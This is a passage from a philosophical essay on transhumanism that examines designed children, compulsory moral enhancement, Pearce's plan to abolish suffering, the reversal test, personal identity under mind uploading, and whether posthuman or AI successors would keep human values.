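4. Parents who choose a child's genes to suit their own plans therefore threaten both her freedom and her equality with them.

Bostrom answers that the child has no less choice than if her genes had been left to chance. She may have more, because health, intelligence and self-control "tend to open more life paths than they block". He also notes that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

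The comparison with IVF is limited, because parents who use IVF do not choose their children's talents. The point about open life paths is better, though it does not cover every case. Parents who give a daughter a strong immune system leave her free to use it as she likes, but if they give her a pianist's hands and a craving for applause, they have a particular life in mind, and Habermas's complaint about them seems fair. Hans Jonas, another German philosopher, had warned of "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies that our descendants will have better technology than we do and can undo what they dislike. But a daughter whose parents also made her docile may never want to undo their choices.

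Someone who values both parents' choice and children's freedom faces a trade-off. A sensible compromise is to allow general-purpose improvements and restrict narrow ones. Only designed children could provide evidence of whether they in fact feel less free.

### When everyone else is doing it

Habermas's objection does not seem to apply to an adult who chooses for herself, but other people's choices can still constrain hers. Fukuyama asks, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?"

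If a hundred equally good candidates apply for ten jobs, each has a one-in-ten chance. Suppose a drug improves concentration but causes regular headaches. A candidate who takes it alone is almost sure of a job, but if everyone else takes it and she doesn't, she has almost no chance. So each candidate who wants a job badly enough takes the drug whatever the others do. Once all of them have taken it, each has a one-in-ten chance again, but now with headaches. All of them would have preferred a rule against the drug, even though no law required anyone to take it.

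The result is less bleak if the candidates are surgeons, because their patients benefit from the extra concentration. Competition wastes effort when the advantage is purely relative, but most real enhancements would probably combine a relative advantage with benefits that don't depend on outdoing others.

Some transhumanists use the same pressure as an argument for going ahead. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, reconstructs this argument as an arms race in which those who restrain their research become vulnerable to those who don't. Rubin, a critic of the movement, accepts that this makes restraint difficult but denies that restraint is impossible. He notes that even Kurzweil joined the computer scientist Bill Joy, a critic of such technologies, in objecting to the publication of the 1918 flu virus genome.

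Transhumanists who value choice face a trade-off between the freedom to enhance oneself and a real freedom to refuse. Vita-More's morphological freedom protects people from being forced to change their bodies, but not from losing their jobs if they refuse. Banning an enhancement drug would protect people who want to refuse it, but would also stop others from choosing it. Milder remedies, such as barring employers from asking about enhancements, would help only where the advantage does not show in people's work.

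### Moral enhancement and compulsion

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued for making some enhancement compulsory. Savulescu is a prominent defender of enhancement, but in a 2008 article he and Persson warned against making people cleverer without also making them morally better.

1. It is easier to do great harm than great good, and technology keeps increasing the harm that one person or a small group can do.
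2. Our moral feelings evolved for life in small groups, so we care too little about strangers and the distant future.
3. Enhancing intelligence gives more people the power to cause a catastrophe, and education improves their motives too slowly to keep up.
4. We therefore urgently need research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.
5. The people who most need such a treatment are the least likely to volunteer, so a safe and effective one should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water.

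The last step conflicts most sharply with transhumanist commitments to choice. John Harris, a philosopher who strongly supports enhancement, objected that virtue requires the "freedom to fall". He thought that doing right would not be admirable in someone who could not do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that nobody thinks people who are kind by nature are less free because of it. They also argued that freedom is one value among several, and that giving up the freedom to commit mass murder would be worth it.

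Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris seems right, since a treatment that makes people care more about strangers doesn't stop them from deciding what to do. But it does not address who would run the programme. The officials who decide what counts as moral improvement would be unenhanced, with all the biases the treatment is meant to correct, and they might find docile citizens more convenient than just ones. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged that research on such treatments had barely begun, so for now the argument is about a hypothetical drug.

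Bostrom says that a liberal democracy should normally restrict people's freedom over their bodies only when they abuse it to harm someone else. Universal treatment would break this rule, because most of those treated would never have harmed anyone. But Bostrom also demands that the makers of extremely powerful beings ensure that those beings have humane inclinations, which suggests a narrower policy. The state could leave ordinary people alone and require a moral safeguard only from those who want dangerous new powers, as it requires a licence from pilots. That would address much of what Persson and Savulescu fear, though it would miss a terrorist of average intelligence with a home laboratory.

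A transhumanist who treats control over one's own body as absolute can't consistently accept any compulsory moral enhancement. For everyone else, it is a trade-off between choice and safety, and how much choice to give up depends on how likely the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

Pearce wants to end suffering in humans and other animals. He considers electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, better drugs and genetic engineering, and prefers genetic engineering. Electrodes would produce uniform bliss, and people in that state would neither respond to their surroundings nor want to raise children. Genetic changes could instead raise the level around which a person's mood rises and falls. In an interview (Raal 2025, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*), Pearce puts the present human range at −10 to +10 and imagines one of +70 to +100. Even a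 bad day would then feel better than anything we know, but it would still feel worse than a good day, so people could still learn from their mistakes.

He also thinks people could keep most of their existing preferences. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still prefer Mozart, but would enjoy both much more.

Pearce argues that if it is wrong for me to be in agony, it is wrong for anyone, because there is nothing special about being me. In his view, once we can remove a creature's agony, leaving it in place makes us complicit, so we will have a duty to use the technology when it arrives. Pearce (2026) calls abolition "morally obligatory".

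Pearce's proposal to end suffering raises an obvious worry about people who don't want theirs ended. In a reply on his website, HedWeb, he says that he is not urging "coercive happiness" and that the change should be available as an option. This fits with his usual description of his target as *involuntary* suffering. A poet who wants to keep her melancholy has chosen it, so his goal doesn't require changing her.

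The poet's daughter is a harder case because her melancholy would be involuntary. Pearce's principle therefore seems to condemn the poet's choice to have a child with the same temperament. In 2007 he found it "hard to envisage" a future society that would allow anyone deliberately to create a predisposition to depression or anxiety, or even the ordinary miseries of unenhanced minds. He expected collective control over reproduction to tighten anyway, because people who don't age can't keep multiplying in a finite space. If he is right, adults could refuse the treatment for themselves but not for their children, and the option of an unenhanced life would disappear within a generation or so. Pearce answers the objection about consent by correctly pointing out that parents already impose a language, an upbringing and an economic system on their children, but this supports the poet's choice as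 much as his.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, giving priority to preventing suffering over producing happiness. While discussing the objection that his ethics would favour destroying the world, he told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering. In practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life, because he thinks this reduces suffering. Such a law may be a good safeguard, but his view gives individual choice no independent weight, whereas a libertarian transhumanist values choice for its own sake.

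Transhumanists disagree about how to weigh abolishing suffering against leaving people free. Pearce treats the conflict as a trade-off and favours abolition when the sufferer has not consented. He would be inconsistent only if he also gave parents an unlimited right to decide for their children.

### Whether humanism needs a fixed human nature

Fukuyama and Kass assume there is a human nature worth protecting. If humanists must share this assumption, no one who wants to redesign human nature can be a humanist.

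Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), one of the most famous texts of Renaissance humanism, suggests otherwise. In it, God tells Adam that he has no fixed place or form and must shape himself. Transhumanists understandably like this passage. But although Adam can sink to the level of the beasts or rise towards the divine, God has already determined which is higher.

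Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, also denies that human nature is fixed. She takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that humans have to make themselves and never finish doing so. But she criticizes transhumanism, arguing in *Technology and the Virtues* that we can't remake ourselves well unless we know what to wish for, which takes practical wisdom and other virtues that no device supplies. A person can therefore reject Fukuyama's idea of a human essence and still think the transhumanist programme unwise.

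Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) belongs to a tradition that gives the opposite answer. In Catholic teaching, human nature comes from God, who creates every person in his image. A person's dignity rests on that relation and not on her abilities, so a newborn has as much of it as a genius. This is a firmer basis for equality than Factor X, because no drug or disability could change how much dignity Ada or Maria has. But enhancement could not take away a person's dignity either, so a Catholic who opposes it needs another argument, such as that the body is a gift and people should not treat it as raw material.

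Such arguments need not prohibit all enhancement. *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law*, an essay in The New Atlantis, judges possible enhancements by an account of what human persons are. The Catholic view remains an external criticism for most transhumanists, since they do not believe in a creator. But a Catholic transhumanist would be inconsistent if they thought human nature was both a gift to be respected and a rough draft.

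Secular humanists seem to need only that people can reason, care about one another and answer for what they do, not that human nature is fixed. Without these abilities, ideas of freedom and equality would not apply to anyone. Bostrom claims only that human nature is "improvable". He says that a hunter-gatherer might already think us posthuman because of our cities, telephones and long lives, and we have not lost our dignity. Discover's *The Most Dangerous Idea in the World* goes much further and says that "we must raze human nature itself". Its targets are suffering, disease and death, but human nature also includes reason and compassion, which a humanist can't want to raze.

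Fukuyama's argument that our good and bad traits are linked is better than his argument about essence. He says that without violence we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love, so someone who removed the bad traits might accidentally remove the good ones too. Pearce, who is open to eliminating jealousy outright, evidently thinks love can survive without it. Whether a good trait depends on a bad one is an open factual question that has to be answered separately for each pair. This uncertainty gives a humanist good reason to proceed slowly, even if she has no attachment to human nature as such.

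### The reversal test

Defenders of enhancement often suspect that their opponents simply prefer whatever they are used to. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to check, which they called the reversal test. If someone thinks that increasing a human trait would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, she has to explain why its current level is best. If she can't, she probably has a status quo bias.

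Bostrom and Ord's main example was intelligence. Few people who oppose raising average intelligence want to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the right level, especially since it selects for reproduction rather than good lives. They accept that there can be legitimate reasons to oppose a change in either direction. Evolution may have balanced intelligence against something else, such as the size of a baby's head at birth. The change may also be difficult to make, or its risks may outweigh its benefits.

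A second version, the double reversal test, deals with some of these. In it, a chemical is about to get into the water supply and make everyone slightly less intelligent, but scientists can prevent the loss with a gene therapy that raises intelligence by the same amount. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. If we wouldn't then undo the therapy to return to the old level, it is hard to explain why we shouldn't have used it without the chemical.

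The test works well for modest changes to a trait that varies along a scale, but much less well for radical ones. A critic who says that any change would be for the worse is claiming that the present level happens to be the best one, and under the test she rightly has to explain that coincidence. A critic who objects only to a thousandfold change has no such coincidence to explain, because she can agree that a small increase would be good. The value of a life may rise for a while as the trait increases and then fall, as it does with height, where a few extra centimetres are useful but ten extra metres would be disastrous.

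Becoming posthuman may not be a movement along a scale. The closest thing to its reverse may be becoming a chimpanzee. Most people would refuse both, and in each case they can say that their friendships, projects and ways of understanding the world would not survive the change. That reason may be mistaken, but it is more than a habit of preferring the status quo.

Pearce uses a thought experiment that resembles the reversal test. He imagines that we meet an alien civilisation whose members have long enjoyed lifelong bliss, and asks whether we would urge them to bring suffering back. Hardly anyone would, and he concludes that our attachment to suffering is mostly status quo bias. Rubin instead imagines the aliens sending a fleet to rebuild our minds and ecosystems so that nobody suffers, and thinks that we would be alarmed. A person can consistently leave the happy aliens alone and turn the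 fleet away, because in both cases she lets a population decide about its own minds. Her answers would not show whether a population should choose bliss.

Applying the test one small step at a time does not help either. Someone might approve of each of a thousand modest enhancements, but by the five hundredth, the earlier ones may have changed what she values, so her approval no longer comes from the judgement she started with.

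## Whether the enhanced person would be the same person

A woman who goes through a thousand enhancements may stop existing at some point in the process. If the resulting posthuman is somebody else, that other person gets the long life and the brilliant mind. This is a serious problem for transhumanists, because they usually recommend enhancement as good for the person who has it. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self, who says that if all goes well he will be "your actual future".

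In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, the philosopher Ralph Weir (2024) argues that the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman conflicts with the usual reason for thinking it possible. His target is the plan to replace the human nervous system with artificial parts. Its supporters hope to last longer, since brains decay and computer files can be backed up, and to become more intelligent than brain tissue allows. Weir sets aside moderate transhumanists, who might only want a healthy biological body at 150.

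Mind uploading would benefit a volunteer only if engineers can reproduce the functions of her brain, the result is conscious, and the result is still her. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers defends the possibility of conscious uploads by imagining that surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would never change, so if her consciousness faded along the way, she would go on insisting that it hadn't. Chalmers finds that hard to believe. But he also points out that a perfect twin would have the same kind of consciousness as the original and still be a different person, so a conscious upload of the volunteer might be someone else.

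### Two views of identity

Suppose surgeons are about to replace half of Nora's brain with powerful silicon circuits. She knows that someone will wake up with the remaining half of her brain and many of her memories, and she wants to know whether it will be her. Most people feel that there must be an answer. Either Nora will have the experience of waking up or someone else will, and it is hard to see how she could partly have it. On this further-fact view, which Weir calls the intuitive view, being the same person is an all-or-nothing fact beyond all the physical and psychological facts. The philosophers Joseph Butler and Richard Swinburne defended this view and accepted that it requires an indivisible soul.

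The British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the most influential modern work on the subject, rejected souls and took the continuity view, that a person's survival consists in psychological or physical continuity, which comes in degrees. He compared people with nations. After the Norman Conquest of 1066, England kept some of its institutions and lost others. A historian who knew exactly what had changed would learn nothing more about the past by deciding whether to call it the same nation. Similarly, once Nora knows how much of her mind and brain will carry over, she has nothing more to learn about whether she will survive.

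Transhumanists mostly take the continuity view, and their hopes for uploading rest on it. In the FAQ, Bostrom calls it "widely accepted" that people survive as long as their memories, values and dispositions persist and their earlier stages help cause the later ones. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts for years although the molecules change every millisecond.

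Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of identity, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter, and 38 per cent leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while 31 per cent leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

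### One upload and two uploads

Uploading creates a difficulty for the continuity view, because a computer can run a pattern twice.

1. A machine scans Nora's brain, destroys it, and runs her mind on Computer 1. The upload has her memories and plans, so on the continuity view it is Nora.
2. Now suppose that the machine runs her mind on Computer 2 as well. Each upload is as continuous with her as the other.
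3. They cannot both be Nora. If each were identical to her, they would be identical to each other, but one might be playing chess while the other sleeps.
4. It can't be that only one of them is Nora, because neither has a better claim.
5. So neither is Nora, and she has ceased to exist.

Parfit made this result part of his definition, so a future person is Nora only if the continuity between them has not branched. The definition is consistent but strange. Under it, whether the upload on Computer 1 is Nora depends on whether a technician has switched on a second machine in another building, although this makes no difference to that upload.

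Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. If one upload is as good for Nora as ordinary survival, a second can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. "How can a double success be a failure?" he asked. The half-brain case also leads to this conclusion. On the continuity view, whether the patient who wakes up counts as Nora depends on how much continuity people decide to require. That decision is partly arbitrary, so nothing as important as a reason to live should depend on it. Nora can sensibly want someone to remember her life and finish her work, but she should not care whether that person is her.

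### Weir's dilemma

Weir turns Parfit's conclusion against the transhumanists.

1. The usual reason for becoming posthuman is that you will escape death and enjoy a far better life.
2. This is a good reason only if your own future existence matters a great deal.
3. If the continuity view is true, your own future existence does not matter in that way.
4. So the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman presupposes the further-fact view.
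5. The usual reason for thinking that you could become posthuman is that you are a pattern, which presupposes the continuity view.
6. The two views cannot both be true, so the usual case for transhumanism is inconsistent.

A transhumanist can respond by denying step 3, by finding a different reason to expect survival, or by giving up the appeal to survival. Weir thinks each response either fails or leaves a much more modest transhumanism.

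### Whether a pattern is worth caring about

The philosopher Ernest Sosa denies step 3. He imagines someone who loves cubes but is indifferent to square faces, and who then discovers that cubes are solids with six square faces. She should start to value such solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Sosa thinks people who learn that survival is unbranched continuity should likewise start to value unbranched continuity.

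Weir replies with a different comparison. Someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably stop valuing it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on why people care about survival. If Nora cares because she thinks she has an indivisible soul, she is like the person who valued amethyst. If she wants to see her grandchildren grow up and to finish her book, continuity may give her everything she wanted. Most people have probably never distinguished between these reasons.

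Sosa still has to say that a second upload is as bad for Nora as death, which is hard to accept. The philosopher Mark Johnston avoids this by allowing her to extend her self-concern to both uploads. He considers this a reasonable response to a bizarre case, and holds that identity still matters in normal life. Weir points out that transhumanists want to make the bizarre cases normal. A company that offered uploading would have to tell customers that making two copies would end their existence but that they needn't worry about it.

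David Lewis, an American philosopher, tried to show that wanting continuity is the same as wanting to survive. On his account, if Nora is going to be uploaded twice, there were two people all along. They share one body and mind until the upload, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and both survive it. Parfit thought that division was still a counterexample. If a fault destroys Computer 2 soon after the upload, one of the two people dies, although before the upload she was fully continuous with the one who lives on. She has continuity without survival, so wanting continuity is different from wanting to survive. Lewis conceded that in such a case she could rationally want only that someone continuous with her live on. He also admitted that any cut-off for how much continuity survival requires is "more or less arbitrary".

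A better reply for transhumanists is to accept Parfit's conclusion and ask how much they lose by it. Parfit (1987) imagined meeting, shortly before his death, a replica of himself who would look after his children and write the book he had planned. He wrote that, on the continuity view, he should regard this prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival". A transhumanist can take this as a reason to value replicas more, while Weir takes it as a reason to value ordinary survival less. The comparison doesn't favour either reading. But anyone who rejects souls faces the same question when she saves for a pension. If she can reasonably care about the old woman who will draw it, she can reasonably care about an upload that resembles her at least as closely.

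This answers Weir for an upload whose mind is unaltered. It helps less with posthumans, because on Parfit's view our concern for a future self should weaken as our psychological continuity with that self weakens. Weir infers that people who value continuity should prefer enhancements that change them as little as possible.

### Replacing a brain gradually

A transhumanist could instead adopt the further-fact view, on which survival clearly matters, and look for another reason to expect to survive. Chalmers offers an argument that does not depend on either view.

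1. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Nora's brain with a circuit that does the same job. She survives this. Otherwise, the everyday death of brain cells might be killing people without their knowing it.
2. Each later step is like the first, so she survives all hundred.
3. Speeding up the process from years to hours or seconds makes no difference in principle.
4. So she would also survive if the surgeons replaced her whole brain at once.

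In *Future Minds*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2008) gives a similarly strong argument for the other side. She adapts an example of Parfit's in which scientists scan an astronaut on Earth and build a copy of her on a distant planet. If the astronaut survives the scan, the copy is plainly not her, because she is still on Earth. Destroying her does nothing to the copy, so the copy isn't her in that case either. Believers in the continuity view can reply that survival may depend on whether there is a rival candidate for being her. Believers in the further fact can't give this reply, since they have no reason to expect a soul to move to the copy when the original dies. Chalmers sets out a version of this argument himself and says he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain.

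Weir also objects to Chalmers's second step. He thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would preserve the brain's functions, but this helps Chalmers only if preserving the functions preserves the person, which is what he set out to prove. Chalmers also appeals to the unbroken stream of consciousness during gradual replacement. Schneider and her colleague Joseph Corabi answer that one person's experience might be followed by another's without any gap.

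These objections work, but they also undermine everyday confidence in our own survival. If identity is independent of everything anyone can observe, nobody can show that they survived last night's sleep. Weir advises believers in the further fact to keep enhancements moderate. He notes that Christians can rely on God to bring the right soul to heaven, but engineers cannot track souls, and a superintelligent AI would have no data about them either.

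In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber defends gradual replacement on other grounds. He argues that an object persists when its earlier states cause its later ones from within, and that a new part belongs to the old object once it has worked alongside the other parts for a while. In his simplified model, an object has a hundred parts and a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 parts are established after ten units. Replacing five per unit leaves 85 established, and replacing ten leaves 70. If all the parts are replaced at once, none are established. Slow replacement could therefore leave Nora with the same brain, now made of silicon, whereas scanning and copying would destroy her brain and build another. Weber accepts that between the two there must be a sharp cut-off or a range of cases in which it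 is indeterminate whether she survives.

Transhumanists who accepted Weber's position would have to give up two of the advantages Bostrom lists for being an upload, because nobody could survive by being restored from a back-up or by travelling as data at the speed of light. The position also does not save step 3 of the dilemma. Weber makes survival depend on degrees of causal connection, so Parfit could still ask why survival of that kind should matter.

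### When the mind changes too

So far the surgeons have tried to keep Nora's mind as it was, whereas transhumanists want to change the minds they enhance. Schneider imagines a customer who buys a better working memory, extends her lifespan, is posthuman by 2060 and becomes superintelligent by 2600. Schneider argues that if any of these changes removes one of her essential properties, the sharper mind will belong to someone else, and choosing that change knowingly would be "tantamount to suicide".

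People who think a person is a pattern need to say which changes the pattern can survive. Some cases are easy, since tiny robots that repair ageing cells would preserve a person's pattern and erasing all memory of childhood would not. Schneider doubts that anyone has a principled answer for cases in between, such as a memory chip for law school, a new sense like echolocation, or the deletion of a bad relationship. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many of these intermediate changes.

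Thomas Reid's 1785 objection to memory theories of identity shows why the question is hard to answer. He described a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a flogging he received as a boy, which the officer remembered. If remembering makes people identical, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible. The usual repair is to require only a chain of overlapping memories and other connections. But such a chain can link Nora to a being that has almost nothing in common with her. Suppose she loses 1 per cent of what remains of her original memories and character each year. After a century she has about 37 per cent of them, and after five hundred years less than 1 per cent. The chain never breaks, so by this standard she survives, but she has little of what made survival attractive. Even ordinary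 ageing could do this to someone who lived long enough.

Bostrom concedes that some ways of being may be possible but "not possible for us", because any being of that kind would be too different from us to be one of us. He compares this with the doubt whether a soul purified for heaven would still be the same person. He also thinks that people can survive larger additions than subtractions. If Nora keeps her important memories, activities and feelings, gaining new abilities should not easily end her existence. That seems plausible for perfect pitch. It seems less plausible for an intellect so great that her old activities would look like a toddler's games, because she might remember them but lose all interest in them.

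Other transhumanists have proposed ways to stay within the limit. Mark Walker recommends many small steps. On his view, Nora could claim a right to each step, but not to becoming posthuman overnight. In his doctoral thesis, More made values central to identity, so that a transformed person is still the same if she fulfils the values she started with. He concluded that people who value self-transformation can change more without losing their identity. On this theory, an operation that preserves an enthusiast might end the existence of her sister, who has doubts about self-transformation. Hughes objects that posthumans are as likely to revise their inherited values as their inherited biology.

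Nora might have reason to refuse enhancement even if she would survive it. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar argues that she could lose what makes her future worth having to her. We care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they tell us about human beings, and we care about the distinctively human ways we relate to those we love. A posthuman Nora might find both trivial. Agar thinks that her future existence would then be worth less to her now, even if it were hers. Bostrom could answer that she may come to value better things, but Nora has to decide before she can appreciate them.

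### Whether a materialist can believe in a self

Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity*, uses neuroscience to support the last of his seven tensions, which concerns the self. When surgeons cut the connection between a patient's brain hemispheres, the two halves can pursue conflicting goals. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that the brain produces a useful feeling of being a self, but that no real self exists. Yet transhumanists plan as if one enduring individual would receive the benefits of a thousand years of upgrades.

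The evidence Hughes cites counts against a simple, indivisible self, but it doesn't show that there are no persons. He and Schneider both list Parfit among those who deny that persons exist. But in *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit says that a person is an entity that has a body, thoughts and other experiences, and that her existence just consists in these. He compares a person to a bronze statue. Melting the statue destroys it but not the bronze, so the two are different things, though the statue contains nothing except bronze. A materialist can believe that Nora exists in the same way. The materialist contradicts herself only if she also expects something indivisible to pass through every upgrade, and Kurzweil, who says he is a pattern, doesn't expect this.

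Hughes holds that the self is an illusion and that people can live well without it. Schneider had asked whether someone who enhances herself is merely planning for the well-being of her "closest continuent", the later being most continuous with her. Hughes answers that people do this all the time, and says that the idea first drew him to Buddhism. He is less comfortable about politics, because rights, votes and punishments all rest on the assumption that the same individual persists, and he admits that he cannot say what would replace them. One suggestion is that the law should keep the fiction of a lasting person because it is useful.

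Individual choice, one of the movement's main commitments, also depends on that fiction. If the posthuman is still Nora, she has exercised a right over her own body. Otherwise, she has created a new person without that person's consent, and Habermas's worry about designed children applies to her as well.

### From surviving to creating good lives

Weir has not shown that transhumanism is self-contradictory, because philosophers still dispute step 3 of his argument. Someone can consistently believe that she is a pattern, deny that this makes her future unimportant, and want to be uploaded. She would be inconsistent if she accepted Parfit's conclusion and still thought her own survival mattered for its own sake. But the tension grows with the size of the change. The promise that "you" will enjoy a superintelligent life in 2600 is weak on either view. If the continuity view is right, very little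 may connect you to that being, and if there is a further fact, nobody could tell whether it was you.

For such distant futures, transhumanists would do better to argue from the value of creating good lives than from the survival of the same person. Bostrom writes that preserving identity "is not everything" and that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves flourished. He also gives the reason that posthumans might lead better lives. Weir objects that few people would be excited by leaving behind digital replicas that are not really them. He is probably right, but his objection applies to a rationale based on continuity, and if the aim is to create good lives, it doesn't matter whether the people who live them resemble Nora.

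The change would remove Nora's self-interested reason to pay for cryonics or an upload, so the movement would have to appeal to her generosity. It would also weaken Bostrom's argument for hurrying, because people who die today have not missed their chance to become posthuman if they never had one. Longer and healthier human lives would remain a good reason for speed, though a much less radical one.

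The new rationale also weakens a protection for people who are already alive. Bostrom considers a case in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people then living and replaces them with as many similar people. He condemns it because it involves billions of involuntary deaths. If the only aim were to create good lives, the replacement would be no loss, and slightly happier newcomers would make it an improvement. Transhumanists can still condemn it by insisting that existing people have a right not to be killed. But they would have to defend that right separately, and could not appeal to the claim that survival matters above everything if they had given it up. They would also need to know much more about what posthumans would value, since Nora could no longer support a posthuman future on the ground that she would be there to enjoy it.

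## Whether successors would keep human values

If Nora will not be there to enjoy a posthuman future, her reasons for wanting one depend on what its inhabitants care about. She might gladly help to bring about a civilisation that valued friendship, music and fairness, even if nobody in it was her. She would have much less reason to help one that valued only its own growth. Transhumanists often reassure people like Nora that our successors would carry on human values, which can mean any of these claims:

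1. Successors will hold the values that people hold now.
2. Successors will hold values that we would endorse if we thought carefully enough, even if we don't hold them yet.
3. Successors will descend from us, because we gave birth to them, copied them from our brains or built them.

Aristotle defended slavery, which we reject even though we descend from his civilisation. We may hold values he would have endorsed on reflection, if a longer argument would have changed his mind. A machine that tortured everyone it met would still descend from the engineers who built it, so descent alone guarantees very little about a successor's values.

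### Sliding from one claim to another

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for *Extropy* in the 1990s, argues that because future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", anyone who fights them as rivals is making an evolutionary mistake.

1. A person's "genes", in a broad sense, are whatever parts of her shape her own and her descendants' behaviour. In humans, most of these are now cultural.
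2. People are giving AIs tendencies to value love, laughter, art, law and democracy.
3. Those AIs will tend to pass the same tendencies on to the AIs they help to build.
4. AIs will therefore carry our genes, which makes them our descendants.

Hanson counts an AI as a descendant only if it has inherited our values, so he can't use its descent as evidence that it has them. Steps 2 and 3 are predictions, and if they proved false for an AI, it would not be a descendant in his sense. But a reader who takes "descendant" in the ordinary sense may conclude that we owe a parent's loyalty to anything we build, whatever it values.

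Hanson also appeals to natural selection, which favours creatures that favour their offspring. That explains why we have such feelings, but it doesn't show that we should act on them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The germ would have proved fitter than its victims, but the outcome would still be bad.

Critics of transhumanism can also infer too much from a change in values. Showing that posthumans won't share our present values does not show that their world would be worthless, because values can change for the better, as they did when we dropped several of Aristotle's.

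### Values that we may already have

Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* makes the most careful attempt to connect posthuman values with ours. It relies on a theory the philosopher David Lewis set out in 1989, on which something is a value for a person exactly when she would want to want it if she knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as possible. Lewis requires wanting to want it, rather than simply wanting it, because people sometimes have desires they would rather be without, such as a smoker's desire for a cigarette.

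On Lewis's theory, string quartets are already a value for an eight-year-old boy who finds them boring if he would want to love them once he knew them well and had thought about it, even though he would reject the idea now. Bostrom thinks that we may likewise have values we don't yet recognize.

1. We are not acquainted with posthuman ways of living, and we don't think as clearly as possible.
2. There may be things in posthuman life that we would want to want if we were and did.
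3. Those things are values for us now, because of dispositions that we have now.
4. So we can explore posthuman values without giving up our own.

The argument seems valid, and it answers critics who think that anyone attracted to posthuman values must be betraying human ones. But Bostrom concludes only that some posthuman values *may* be ours. He doesn't show that future posthumans will hold those values, rather than others that we would reject however well we knew them. To reassure Nora on that point, he would also need to argue that design or evolution will favour the values we would endorse, and he gives reasons to doubt that they will in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

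Lewis's test also becomes hard to apply when experiencing a way of life changes the person judging it. Suppose there are two posthuman ways of life, one devoted to an art that we can't perceive and the other to a kind of solitary trance. Nobody can know either without living it, and anyone who lives either for a year comes to love it and look down on the other. Nora will then want to want whichever she tries first. She would know her subject and think clearly in either case, so the theory's answer depends on the order in which she tries them.

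Giving a woman both experiences before she decides doesn't help. As the philosopher David Sobel argued in the 1990s, some lives depend on ignorance of others. If she has been a sceptic, she can't find out what it is like never to have doubted.

The difficulty is greatest for values that only posthumans can appreciate, which is where Bostrom most needs the theory. The chimpanzees in his comparison would need something like human brains to judge human philosophy, so their verdict would tell us what humans want rather than what chimpanzees want. Similarly, if Nora needs a posthuman brain to appreciate a posthuman value, she would be judging it as a posthuman, and we would expect posthumans to approve of posthuman life.

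A defender of Bostrom could count only the changes that Nora would now accept as learning. Music lessons would qualify, because they help the boy hear what is in the quartet, but an operation that simply installed a love of quartets would not. This seems the right distinction, but the theory would then cover fewer posthuman values, since many might be reachable only by operation. Bostrom partly concedes the point when he says that we may not know which parts of ourselves we would sacrifice until we are better acquainted with the options, because by then some of the change has already taken place.

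### How much successors would need to inherit

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a good future requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals, such as the idea that a rule should not depend on who benefits from it. He doesn't ask successors to keep our present opinions, and says he would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand. But he thinks such a civilisation will appear only if its members inherit enough of our morals and metamorals.

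He supports this by imagining three minds, each missing one human value, and argues that the loss spoils the rest. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. The second values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it can feel the joy of discovery without learning anything. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He isn't sure the third mind is possible.

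Yudkowsky rejects the objection that a superintelligence would notice that endless repetition is pointless. He argues that it is pointless only by a standard the machine doesn't have. Any efficient agent will try a range of options and then settle on the best, like a diner who tries thirty restaurants and then always goes back to her favourite. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution happened to build us that way. To move from human morals towards something better, an agent needs a criterion for "better", and so far that criterion exists only in human brains.

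These cases show that value *can* be fragile when an agent has complete control and lacks something essential, but not how likely successors are to lack it. *On the fragility of values*, a reply on the blog Less Wrong, distinguishes describing human values from mixing them with others. A machine that fully shares our values and also has some odd ones of its own can still make a good world, provided it gives up little to satisfy ours. So the danger is mostly that our values will be described wrongly in the first place. A comment on the post adds that an outcome can be plentiful without anyone aiming at it, as when modern industry produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it.

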